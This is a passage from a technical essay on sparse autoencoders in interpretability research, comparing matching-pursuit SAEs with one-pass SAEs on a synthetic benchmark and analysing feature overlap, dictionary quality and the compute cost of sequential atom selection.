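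Weak random correlations connect all the features. For each input, the generator draws one number per feature from a correlated Gaussian distribution, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's firing probability. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only when its parent fires, and siblings never fire together. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

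Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs on 200 million samples each, varying L0 from 15 to 45 and using five seeds per setting. Each SAE had 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features, because an SAE for a real language model almost certainly has fewer atoms than the model has features. Chanin later assumed that SAEs of this size learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The other 12,288 still contribute to the activations.

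Two scores measure what an SAE has learned. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the atoms $D_j$ with the true directions $f_i$:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} |f_i^\top D_j| .$$

The sum runs over the one-to-one matching that gives the highest total. An MCC of 1 means every atom points exactly along its own feature.

The F1 score treats each atom as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Precision ($P$) is the share of the atom's firings in which that feature is present, and recall ($R$) is the share of the feature's appearances on which the atom fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged over all atoms.

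### The best reconstruction with poor atoms

The MP-SAE explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. Matryoshka SAEs explained little variance but had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. The MP-SAE never had dead atoms, whereas Matryoshka had many at low L0.

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers on the raw activations, using the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features. These classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974.

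The F1 score may somewhat understate matching pursuit's performance, because it counts any coefficient above zero as a firing, and late picks often have very small coefficients. JumpReLU learns a threshold that removes weak firings, and the supervised probes used a threshold tuned for each feature. Tuning a threshold for each MP-SAE atom might raise its precision. It would not change the MCC, which depends only on the atoms' directions.

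### More overlap, better reconstruction

To see how accidental overlap affects each SAE, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and kept L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the 16,384 feature directions overlap more. For random directions, the average overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour rises from about 0.11 in 1,536 dimensions to about 0.25 in 256.

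As overlap increased, the one-pass SAEs explained less variance, while the MP-SAE explained more but its MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the MP-SAE overfits superposition noise, using accidental overlaps to lower its error without learning the true features.

For example, suppose an activation is $d_1 + f$, where $d_1$ and $f$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The dictionary has an atom for $d_1$ but none for $f$. It also has atoms for two features absent from this input: $d_2$, which overlaps with $d_1$ by 0.4, and $d_3$, which overlaps with $f$ by 0.3. All other overlaps are zero, and each encoder may use two atoms.

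| Encoder | Atoms used | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct atom | $d_1$ | 1.00 |
| One pass, two highest scores | $d_1$, $d_2$ | 1.16 |
| Matching pursuit, two picks | $d_1$, $d_3$ | 0.91 |

The one-pass scores are 1, 0.4 and 0.3, so the encoder picks $d_2$ second and duplicates something $d_1$ has already explained. Matching pursuit subtracts $d_1$ first, after which $d_2$ scores 0 and $d_3$ scores 0.3. Both encoders activate an atom whose feature is absent. Training discourages this mistake in the one-pass encoder, where it raises the error, but not in matching pursuit, where it lowers the error.

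The mistake can also change the atom. Suppose the encoder uses $d_3$ both for its own feature and for $f$, which is half as common and equally strong, and the two never occur together. The direction with the lowest squared error is then the leading eigenvector of

$$g\,g^\top + \tfrac{1}{2} f f^\top ,$$

where $g$ is the true direction of the feature that $d_3$ represents. If $g$ and $f$ are orthogonal, the best atom is exactly $g$. With an overlap of 0.15 it turns about 8° towards $f$, and with an overlap of 0.25 about 12°. Its cosine with its own feature falls to 0.99 and 0.98. Accidental overlap therefore does damage the dictionary, though one missing feature has only a small effect on each atom.

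Variance explained can rise without such damage. The best of 4,096 random atoms removes about 0.9% of the energy of a random residual in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 5% in 256. Ten picks would remove less than a tenth of the energy in 1,536 dimensions and roughly a third in 256. Greedy selection can therefore reconstruct better in fewer dimensions even with a random dictionary. The improvement shows that the MP-SAE uses accidental overlaps, but only the MCC and F1 can show how much this harms its features.

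### How much does overlap harm the atoms?

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, repeated the sweep on nearly the same data and give exact MCC values. Their co-authors include Chanin and also Thomas Fel, who helped write both papers on the MP-SAE. All the SAEs have 4,096 atoms, and each value is the average of three seeds:

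| Dimensions | MP-SAE | JumpReLU | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 384 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 256 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The MP-SAE's MCC gets worse as overlap grows, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, but most of the alternatives get worse much faster. Going from 768 to 256 dimensions lowered the MP-SAE's MCC by only 0.03, while BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU lost between 0.19 and 0.25. At the highest overlap, the MP-SAE matched the true features better than any of the one-pass SAEs.

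The small decline in MCC makes the MP-SAE look slightly better than it is, because atoms match features better by chance in fewer dimensions. A random atom's best match among 16,384 features is about 0.11 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.25 in 256, so even a constant MCC would mean that the atoms had learned less. This applies to every SAE in the table and doesn't change their order. JumpReLU's result at 256 dimensions is also partly due to dead atoms, which made up 30% of its dictionary, but BatchTopK had the lowest MCC there with only about 4% dead atoms.

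The first row is harder to explain as overfitting, because accidental overlaps are smallest in 1,536 dimensions and the MP-SAE's MCC is still only 0.71. Most of the difference between its atoms and the true features must therefore have another cause.

Composite atoms are a likely explanation. An atom halfway between an orthogonal parent and child has a cosine of 0.71 with each, though the MCC is an average, so its match with this number may be a coincidence. On the 20-feature tree, the strengths of parent and child varied independently, so a single composite atom fit the pair poorly. In the benchmark, a child's strength scales with its parent's, and the ratio between them varies by only about 13%, so one composite atom leaves less than 1% of the pair's energy unexplained. With 25 picks for about 34 features, the encoder can usually reduce the error more by using its next pick on other features.

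One of the benchmark's ablations fits this explanation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the variation in the features' strengths, the SAEs' MCC rose, as expected if composites become less efficient. They suggest a different but compatible reason, that variable strengths make each feature's direction stand out more. F1 fell because a feature that fires weakly is hard to distinguish from interference.

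### Co-firing and deeper trees

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the random correlations and found that the MP-SAE did not improve relative to the other SAEs as correlations got stronger. It should have improved if choosing atoms one at a time helped to separate features that fire together. Variance explained rose with correlation for every SAE except Matryoshka, whose dead atoms probably prevented the rise, and F1 fell slightly. Both changes probably happened because SAEs merge features that often fire together into one atom, which saves atoms but makes each one a worse detector. The effect on MCC was mixed. Changing the rank of the correlation matrix, which controls how complex the patterns of co-firing are, had almost no effect.

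But this ablation covers only weak correlations. By the generator's formula, the Gaussian variables underlying two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05 at the standard setting. A rule that keeps the correlation matrix valid limits this to about 0.08, however high the setting. Features in the trees co-fire much more strongly, since a child never fires without its parent.

A second ablation made the trees deeper, with two children per feature and six generations below each root. The SAEs ranked the same as before. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, and the MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. This is more direct evidence against the claim that greedy selection recovers hierarchies, because the data contained many hierarchies and each parent was nearly orthogonal to its children, which suits the MP-SAE.

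### What a single pass cannot compute

These results seem to conflict with the proof by O'Neill and colleagues that a one-pass encoder cannot recover all sparse codes. Three features in a plane are enough to see why such an encoder fails. Let their directions be 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad d_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big) .$$

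If coefficients can't be negative and at most two features are present, every point in the plane has exactly one code. The coefficient of $d_1$ is $(1, 0.58)\,x$ when $d_2$ is the other feature present and $(1, -0.58)\,x$ when $d_3$ is, so the points where it equals 1 form a V. A one-pass encoder gives $d_1$ a single linear score, and the points with equal scores form a straight line, so no choice of weights or nonlinearity can reproduce the V.

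The general proof uses the same limit. An encoder that computes $N$ scores from $M$ numbers can vary those scores in at most $M$ dimensions, and $M$ is smaller than $N$ under superposition. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for noisy data in which each feature is either present or absent. If an atom overlaps with another without being parallel to it, no function of a single linear score gives the exact probability that the first atom's feature is present. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether an atom's score is among the $k$ largest depends on all the other scores.

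This limit, which matching pursuit removes, must reduce performance only slightly on the standard benchmark, at least for detecting the more common features. A supervised probe applies one linear map and one threshold per feature, as a JumpReLU encoder does when it decides which atoms fire, and it reaches an F1 of 0.974. The best SAE reaches 0.88. A one-pass encoder with the right weights could close most of that gap, so the SAEs fall short mainly because training doesn't find those weights and the atoms to go with them.

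### Better codes and better dictionaries

In their small setting of 16 features, O'Neill and colleagues also tested coding and dictionary learning separately. With the true dictionary fixed, encoders with a hidden layer matched the true codes nearly 10% better than a one-pass encoder. Optimising the code for each input, starting from the SAE's code, did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding produced better codes than the SAE and learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one.

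Better coding came with a better dictionary there because every input was an exact sum of three features. If a dictionary has room for all 16 features, an accurate solver can reduce the error to zero with the true atoms. In *SynthSAEBench*, 4,096 atoms cannot represent 16,384 features exactly. Even atoms that match true features leave a residual on most inputs, and training can lower the error by shifting the atoms to fit part of that residual.

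A stronger encoder can make the training signal less informative, because it can achieve a low error with many different dictionaries, including wrong ones. A low error is therefore weaker evidence that the atoms are right than it would be with a weak encoder, which needs a dictionary that suits a simple reading of the activation. In the example with $d_3$ and $f$, matching pursuit finds a better code for the current dictionary than the single pass does, but training on that code turns $d_3$ away from its feature.

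A better encoder also can't repair a bad dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE, including an MP-SAE, on artificial data with up to 10,000 features. They then kept the learned dictionaries but replaced the encoders with FISTA, a faster version of the ISTA algorithm that optimises the code for each input. Recovery hardly improved, but it was nearly perfect when FISTA used the true dictionary, so the learned dictionaries were the main obstacle.

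They also learned dictionaries using FISTA itself as the encoder. With 100 features, 10 present at a time, this worked very well given 1,000 training samples, and the MCC of the codes rose from about 0.5 to 0.98. With 5,000 features, the learned atoms had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true directions, and the method did no better than the SAEs. So having a good solver for each input is not enough to learn a good dictionary at scale.

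### A stronger encoder that does not overfit

On their version of the same data, Vafaii and colleagues found a counterexample to the warning that more expressive encoders easily overfit. Their method, BeFOND, estimates for each feature the probability $r_i$ that it is present, and repeatedly updates all the estimates. In the simplest case, with noise of variance one, they settle where

$$r_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_i}}, \qquad u_i = \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + \phi_i^\top x - \tfrac12 \|\phi_i\|_2^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi_i^\top \phi_j\, r_j .$$

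Here $\phi_i$ is the atom and $\pi_i$ is how often its feature normally fires. The last sum subtracts what the other active atoms already explain, which statisticians call explaining away. Matching pursuit does much the same with its residual, but it can only correct an earlier pick with further picks, whereas BeFOND can withdraw an atom later if other atoms turn out to explain the input better.

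BeFOND's MCC stayed between 0.80 and 0.81 as the number of dimensions fell from 1,536 to 384, and Vafaii and colleagues report that it was also the highest of any method at 256. Removing the interaction between atoms at 256 dimensions lowered the MCC to 0.28, close to the score expected from random atoms. Keeping only the suppressing interactions gave 0.69. Subtracting what other atoms explain evidently helps when overlap is high, which supports the basic idea of matching pursuit.

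BeFOND may be less prone to fitting leftovers because it treats a feature as either present at full strength or absent. Matching pursuit can give $d_3$ a coefficient of 0.3 to remove a little of the error. In BeFOND, adding $d_3$ at full strength would raise the squared error in the example from 1 to 1.4. In the formula, the evidence of 0.3 is less than the penalty of 0.5, even before the prior counts against a rare feature. An accidental overlap has to exceed 0.5 before adding the atom reduces the error.

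This design happens to suit the benchmark, where feature strengths vary little. The learning rule also matters. A similar iterative method that updates its dictionary with Adam, the standard optimiser for SAEs, reached an MCC of only 0.71 at 768 dimensions and 0.47 at 256. On Gemma-2-2B, where feature strengths are unknown, BeFOND still beat the one-pass SAEs at single-atom probing with the widest dictionaries, where its accuracy was 0.789 and Matryoshka's was 0.774. So not all encoders that search for a code input by input share the MP-SAE's weaknesses.

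Swapping encoders could show whether an MP-SAE's false firings come from its atoms or from how it picks them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this for one-pass SAEs, using greedy algorithms to encode with their dictionaries. On *SynthSAEBench*, one could run matching pursuit with a Matryoshka dictionary or with the true features. If its F1 were still low, the problem would be in how it picks atoms.

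### The kind of overlap the benchmark contains

The feature directions in *SynthSAEBench* are random, so siblings are no more similar to each other than to unrelated features. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is about 0.2. On the 20-feature tree, sequential selection had a clear advantage over a threshold only when siblings overlapped by about 0.6 or more. The benchmark contains no such siblings, so it does not test the MP-SAE on the geometry it was designed for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they model no feature geometry beyond superposition noise.

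They defend the benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is convincing for failures that real data would also cause, such as merging features because the dictionary is too small, but it is less convincing as support for the benchmark's ranking of encoders. An encoder built for similar siblings could score lower than a simpler one on random directions and still do better where similar siblings are common. However, the ranking does agree with the probing results on Gemma-2-2B, where the features have the model's own geometry.

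The high-overlap end of the sweep may matter less for large models. If features are random directions, overlap depends mostly on the number of dimensions and only weakly on the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the standard benchmark has about as much overlap as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. In 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion features would overlap their nearest neighbours by less than 0.1. Matching pursuit would then have less accidental overlap to exploit, but composite atoms would remain a problem because they depend on which features fire together.

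## What does sequential selection cost, and what does the extra compute buy?

An encoder spends most of its compute scoring atoms. Each score is an inner product of two $m$-dimensional vectors, so scoring a dictionary of $p$ atoms takes $mp$ multiplications. A one-pass encoder scores the dictionary once per activation, while matching pursuit rescores it at every step because each subtraction changes the residual. $T$ steps therefore take $Tmp$ multiplications.

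The MP-SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma-2-2B had 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. At that size, one pass takes about 75 million multiplications, and 85 steps take about 6.4 billion. Gemma-2-2B has roughly 2.6 billion weights and uses each about once per token. Encoding one layer's activation in 85 steps therefore takes more than twice as much arithmetic as running the whole language model, while a one-pass encoder adds about 3%.

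The steps also have to run one after another, because each step needs the residual left by the previous one. This matters less during training, when a GPU (a chip that does many multiplications in parallel) can process thousands of tokens at once within each step, than when someone encodes a few tokens at a time and each step is too small to keep the chip busy.

### Hours of training

In Chanin's comparison, training an ordinary SAE on 300 million tokens took about 2 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Training MP-SAEs that stopped at a residual threshold or a maximum number of steps took about 24 hours, and without those limits it could easily take more than 100. The static variant, which takes exactly 85 steps on every token, trained more than three times faster than the MP-SAEs with those limits, so it needed less than 8 hours.

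The capped version was slower than the static one, although both used about 85 atoms per token. A GPU encodes a whole batch of tokens together, and the batch takes as long as its slowest token. Among thousands of tokens, a few will probably run to the cap, which was 300 steps for the sparser SAE. That is about 3.5 times 85, close to the measured difference in speed. Stopping early on easy tokens therefore saves little time unless the program also removes them from the batch.

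The static MP-SAE took less than four times as long to train as an ordinary SAE, although its encoder does 85 times as much arithmetic. This is partly because training either one requires running the first half of Gemma-2-2B to produce activations, which takes about a billion multiplications per token, more than ten times as many as a one-pass encoder. The backward pass also reduces the difference in training time, because matching pursuit needs gradients only for the atoms it picked. That difference would be larger if the activations had been stored in advance.

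Slow training limits the evidence about MP-SAEs on language models. Researchers often train SAEs on a billion tokens or more, which would take a capped MP-SAE of this size more than three days. If Chanin had given every SAE the same training time instead of the same amount of data, the one-pass SAEs could have trained on about 12 times as many tokens as the capped MP-SAEs, and the difference in reconstruction might have been smaller.

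The extra compute is more manageable on artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes per SAE on one H100. One pass over a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions takes only 3.1 million multiplications. Even 45 steps take less compute than two passes over the larger Gemma dictionary, so training five seeds at every setting is practical.

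### Storing the overlaps

Matching pursuit does not actually have to score the whole dictionary again at each step. It needs the scores $s = D^\top r$, and there is a cheaper way to update them. Let $G = D^\top D$ be the table of all inner products between atoms. When the encoder subtracts $c$ times atom $j$ from the residual, the scores change by

$$s \leftarrow s - c\,G_j ,$$

where $G_j$ is the column of $G$ for atom $j$. This takes $p$ multiplications instead of $mp$.

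In the two-atom example, where the atoms overlap by 0.6, the first scores are 2.6 and 2.2. The encoder picks $d_1$ and subtracts 2.6 times its column, $(1, 0.6)$, which leaves 0 and 0.64. It then picks $d_2$ and subtracts 0.64 times $(0.6, 1)$, which leaves −0.384 and 0. These are the same scores as before, but the encoder never computed a residual. If the stopping rule depends on the size of the error, the encoder can track it by subtracting $c^2$ from the squared error at each step, provided the atoms have length one.

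Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2008), in *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, use this table for OMP. They credit earlier work with the idea of precomputing the overlaps. Their addition is a cheap way to track the error without the residual, so that the search can stop at a chosen accuracy. It relies on the fact that OMP's residual is orthogonal to its reconstruction, which gives

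$$\|r\|_2^2 = \|x\|_2^2 - z^\top G z .$$

They update this quantity from one step to the next, using products that the algorithm has already computed.

Building the table takes extra computation, so Batch-OMP saves operations only when many signals share a dictionary. Rubinstein and colleagues count the operations for signals of 256 numbers, a dictionary of 512 atoms and eight atoms per signal. For a single signal, Batch-OMP needs about 30 times as many operations as standard OMP. For 100 signals it needs less than half as many, and for 100,000 signals about a seventh.

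The saving is much larger at the size of the Gemma SAEs, because the dictionary and the number of steps are both larger. These are the costs for one activation, assuming that the table already exists:

| Encoder | Multiplications | Relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 75 million | 1 |
| Matching pursuit, 85 steps, rescoring every atom | 6.4 billion | 85 |
| Matching pursuit, 300 steps, rescoring every atom | 22.6 billion | 300 |
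| Matching pursuit, 85 steps, stored overlaps | 78 million | 1.04 |
| Batch-OMP, 85 atoms | about 200 million | 2.6 |

With stored overlaps, matching pursuit needs only 4% more multiplications than a one-pass encoder. Storing the overlaps would reduce running time less than it reduces multiplications, because each step would do little arithmetic for every number it reads. GPU memory speed would therefore become the limit, and the steps would still have to run in sequence.

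The table for 32,768 atoms has about 1.07 billion entries. At 32 bits each, they take up 4.3 GB, compared with 0.3 GB for the dictionary itself. This fits comfortably in an H100's 80 GB of memory. But the table's size grows with the square of the number of atoms, so it would take up 69 GB for 131,072 atoms and more than 4,000 GB for a million.

The saving is smaller during training because each dictionary update makes the table out of date. Rubinstein and colleagues designed Batch-OMP for K-SVD, which codes the entire training set between updates, so one table serves all the signals in a round. An SAE updates its dictionary after every batch, so it needs a new table for each one.

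The shortcut should still help. Building the table means scoring every atom against every other, which takes as much compute as 32,768 one-pass encodings. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the size Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues used for their SAEs on the same model, rescoring at each of 85 steps takes as much compute as 348,000 one-pass encodings. Rebuilding the table and then using it takes as much as about 37,000, so the saving falls from a factor of about 82 to about 9. The two methods take equal compute at a batch of roughly 390 tokens.

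The table doesn't have to complicate the gradients either. An encoder could use it to pick the atoms, then repeat the subtractions with only those atoms to get coefficients that automatic differentiation can handle. The second stage takes little compute because it involves 85 atoms instead of 32,768. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues already separate the two stages in their matched-filter SAE, which selects atoms without tracking gradients and then recomputes the selected coefficients with gradients tracked.

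The main software for MP-SAEs does not use this shortcut. The version of SAELens that Chanin used multiplies the residual by the whole dictionary at every step, as does the algorithm in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. His timings are therefore an upper limit on the time the method needs. Some other fast versions of matching pursuit would not work for SAEs. Rubinstein and colleagues describe one that relies on each atom covering only a small part of a long signal, so that each subtraction changes only a few scores, but SAE atoms don't have this structure.

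Another way to save compute is to choose atoms without using the residual. The matched-filter SAE uses as much compute for scoring and decoding as a TopK SAE of the same width. Its two learned maps add about 11 million multiplications per activation on Gemma-2-2B, which is small compared with the compute for 85 sequential selection steps.

### Changing the number of atoms after training

The extra compute lets users change the number of atoms, $k$, without training a new SAE. This is useful because nobody knows how many features a typical activation contains. *From Flat to Hierarchical* varied $k$ at test time on DINOv2 and found that the MP-SAE's error kept falling as $k$ grew. The ReLU SAE's error levelled off because an atom that its encoder has set to zero cannot contribute, and the error of TopK SAEs could increase.

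The difference comes from how each encoder sets the coefficient of an additional atom. Suppose the atoms chosen so far leave a residual $r$, and the encoder adds atom $j$ with coefficient $z$. The squared error changes by

$$\|r - z D_j\|_2^2 - \|r\|_2^2 = z^2 - 2z\,D_j^\top r .$$

Matching pursuit sets an atom's coefficient to its score on the residual, $z = D_j^\top r$, so adding the atom reduces the squared error by $z^2$. TopK computes $z$ from the whole activation, without first subtracting what the other atoms explain. If $z$ is more than twice the atom's score on the residual, adding the atom makes the reconstruction worse. TopK training does nothing to prevent this for atoms added beyond the trained value of $k$, because the reconstruction loss never includes them.

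Matching pursuit's guarantee holds even for random atoms, so it is not evidence that the additional atoms are meaningful. Gao and colleagues showed that a TopK SAE can also gain some of the same flexibility, with little extra compute, if it is trained with a mixture of sparsity levels.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* repeated the test on the small TinyStories model with SAEs saved at different points in training. The error of the fully trained MP-SAE continued to fall beyond the 100 atoms used in training, while that of the TopK SAE rose sharply. However, the error of MP-SAEs from early in training levelled off, much like that of the ReLU SAE.

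This experiment kept the $k$ largest coefficients of the code rather than stopping after $k$ steps, so its result is consistent with the expectation that each step of matching pursuit should reduce the error, however little the dictionary has been trained. Later coefficients depend on the earlier subtractions and can be larger than the earlier coefficients.

For example, let two unit-length atoms have an inner product of −0.5, and let the activation be $2d_1 + 1.8d_2$. The first scores are 1.1 for $d_1$ and 0.8 for $d_2$, so matching pursuit picks $d_1$. Subtracting $1.1d_1$ raises the score of $d_2$ to 1.35, which becomes the second coefficient. Stopping after one step leaves a squared error of 2.43. Running two steps and keeping only the larger coefficient leaves 3.30, because 1.35 is the right coefficient for $d_2$ only after $1.1d_1$ has been subtracted.

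The guarantee therefore does not cover the TinyStories test. Early dictionaries may have relied more on such corrections, or may have returned to the same atoms so often that few distinct ones were left to add. Running the early checkpoints for different numbers of steps would show whether the limit came from the dictionary or from how the test shortened the codes.

### Pursuit only at inference

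One option that uses less compute is to train an ordinary SAE, discard its encoder, and then run a pursuit on its dictionary. Training takes the usual 2 hours, and only the activations being examined need the slower search. The overlap table is also most useful here, because the dictionary no longer changes.

Lewis Smith tested this idea in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), under the name inference-time optimisation. He used gradient pursuit, which approximates OMP. OMP refits its coefficients exactly, usually with matrix decompositions that run poorly on GPUs. Gradient pursuit replaces the refit with one adjustment that needs only matrix multiplication. Each step works as follows:

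1. Score every atom against the residual and add the best one to the set of chosen atoms.
2. Let $g$ contain the scores of the chosen atoms, with zeros elsewhere. This is the direction in which changing their coefficients reduces the squared error fastest.
3. Move all the chosen coefficients together,

$$z \leftarrow \max(z + \eta\,g,\ 0), \qquad \eta = \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{\|Dg\|_2^2} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size that lowers the error most before the clipping at zero.

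In the two-atom example, gradient pursuit's first two steps give the same coefficients as matching pursuit, 2.6 and 0.64. Matching pursuit with the signed rule stalls on the third step, but gradient pursuit lowers the coefficient of $d_1$ to 2.216 because it adjusts the coefficients of all chosen atoms, regardless of which one it just picked.

Google DeepMind's published pseudocode is simple but uses a lot of compute, because it multiplies by the whole dictionary three times per step, once each for the residual, the scores and the step size. For a dictionary the size of Chanin's, 85 steps would take about 19 billion multiplications. Storing only the nonzero coefficients would remove most of the multiplications for the residual and the step size, and the overlap table could reduce the total further.

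Smith's main experiment used a one-layer language model and several SAEs trained with different sparsity penalties. He measured the loss recovered, which is 1 if the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 if it predicts only as well as when the activation is replaced with zeros. At the same L0, gradient pursuit recovered clearly more of the loss than the SAEs' own encoders did. Results were similar at other positions and in larger models. Gradient pursuit performed very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so it still needs a good dictionary.

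Part of the measured gain may come from how L0 counts atoms. One-pass encoders often give many atoms tiny coefficients that hardly affect the reconstruction but count fully towards L0, whereas gradient pursuit tends to give a substantial coefficient to any atom it uses. The team also tried keeping the encoder's $k$ largest atoms and refitting only their coefficients. Gradient pursuit still did better, so it evidently also chose a more useful set of atoms.

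The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, even when gradient pursuit used far fewer atoms. Without pursuit, too, keeping only the 20 largest activations of an SAE trained with about 100 active atoms worked better than training an SAE to use 20. If MP-SAEs behave the same way, it would be better to train them with more steps than they will later use, though that would make training slower still. Choi and colleagues did the opposite, running more steps at test time than in training.

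It is less clear whether the codes are easier to understand. Smith inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability. For one atom he examined closely, the activations from the encoder and gradient pursuit were highly correlated when the feature was strong and almost uncorrelated when it was weak. The weak values may be noise, or the two methods may detect weak features differently. He did not recommend gradient pursuit as a general replacement for the encoder without a more detailed study.

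The dictionary comes from a one-pass SAE, so the search cannot create atoms for structure that the network never uses, though it can still fit noise with existing atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that it also cannot repair poor atoms.

Another alternative that takes little compute is a learned encoder with one hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues report that their gains from better encoding required only a minimal increase in compute. Such an encoder needs two matrix products, however many atoms it selects. If the hidden layer had 2,304 units, one per activation dimension, encoding would take about 7% more multiplications than one pass over a dictionary of Chanin's size.

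The extra compute for a pursuit hardly matters when there are only a few vectors to encode. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* uses gradient pursuit on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and each vector needs encoding only once. In Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model, the decomposition revealed several abstract features related to refusing requests, and combinations of them could steer the model. Running a separate search for each vector may suit this task especially well, because an SAE's encoder is trained on ordinary activations and a steering vector may look quite different from them.

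Matching pursuit can shorten training if it replaces gradient descent. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds a dictionary from a model's own activations. It runs matching pursuit on each new activation with the current dictionary and adds the activation as a new atom if the error is above a threshold. This takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, which made it practical to build dictionaries for Llama-3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

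Replacing activations with these dictionaries' reconstructions harmed predictions about as much as using an SAE's reconstructions on Pythia models, or slightly more, and substantially more on Gemma-2. The atoms may also be hard to interpret individually, because each is a complete activation that combines all the features present at its token, and matching pursuit will readily pick it whenever a similar combination occurs.
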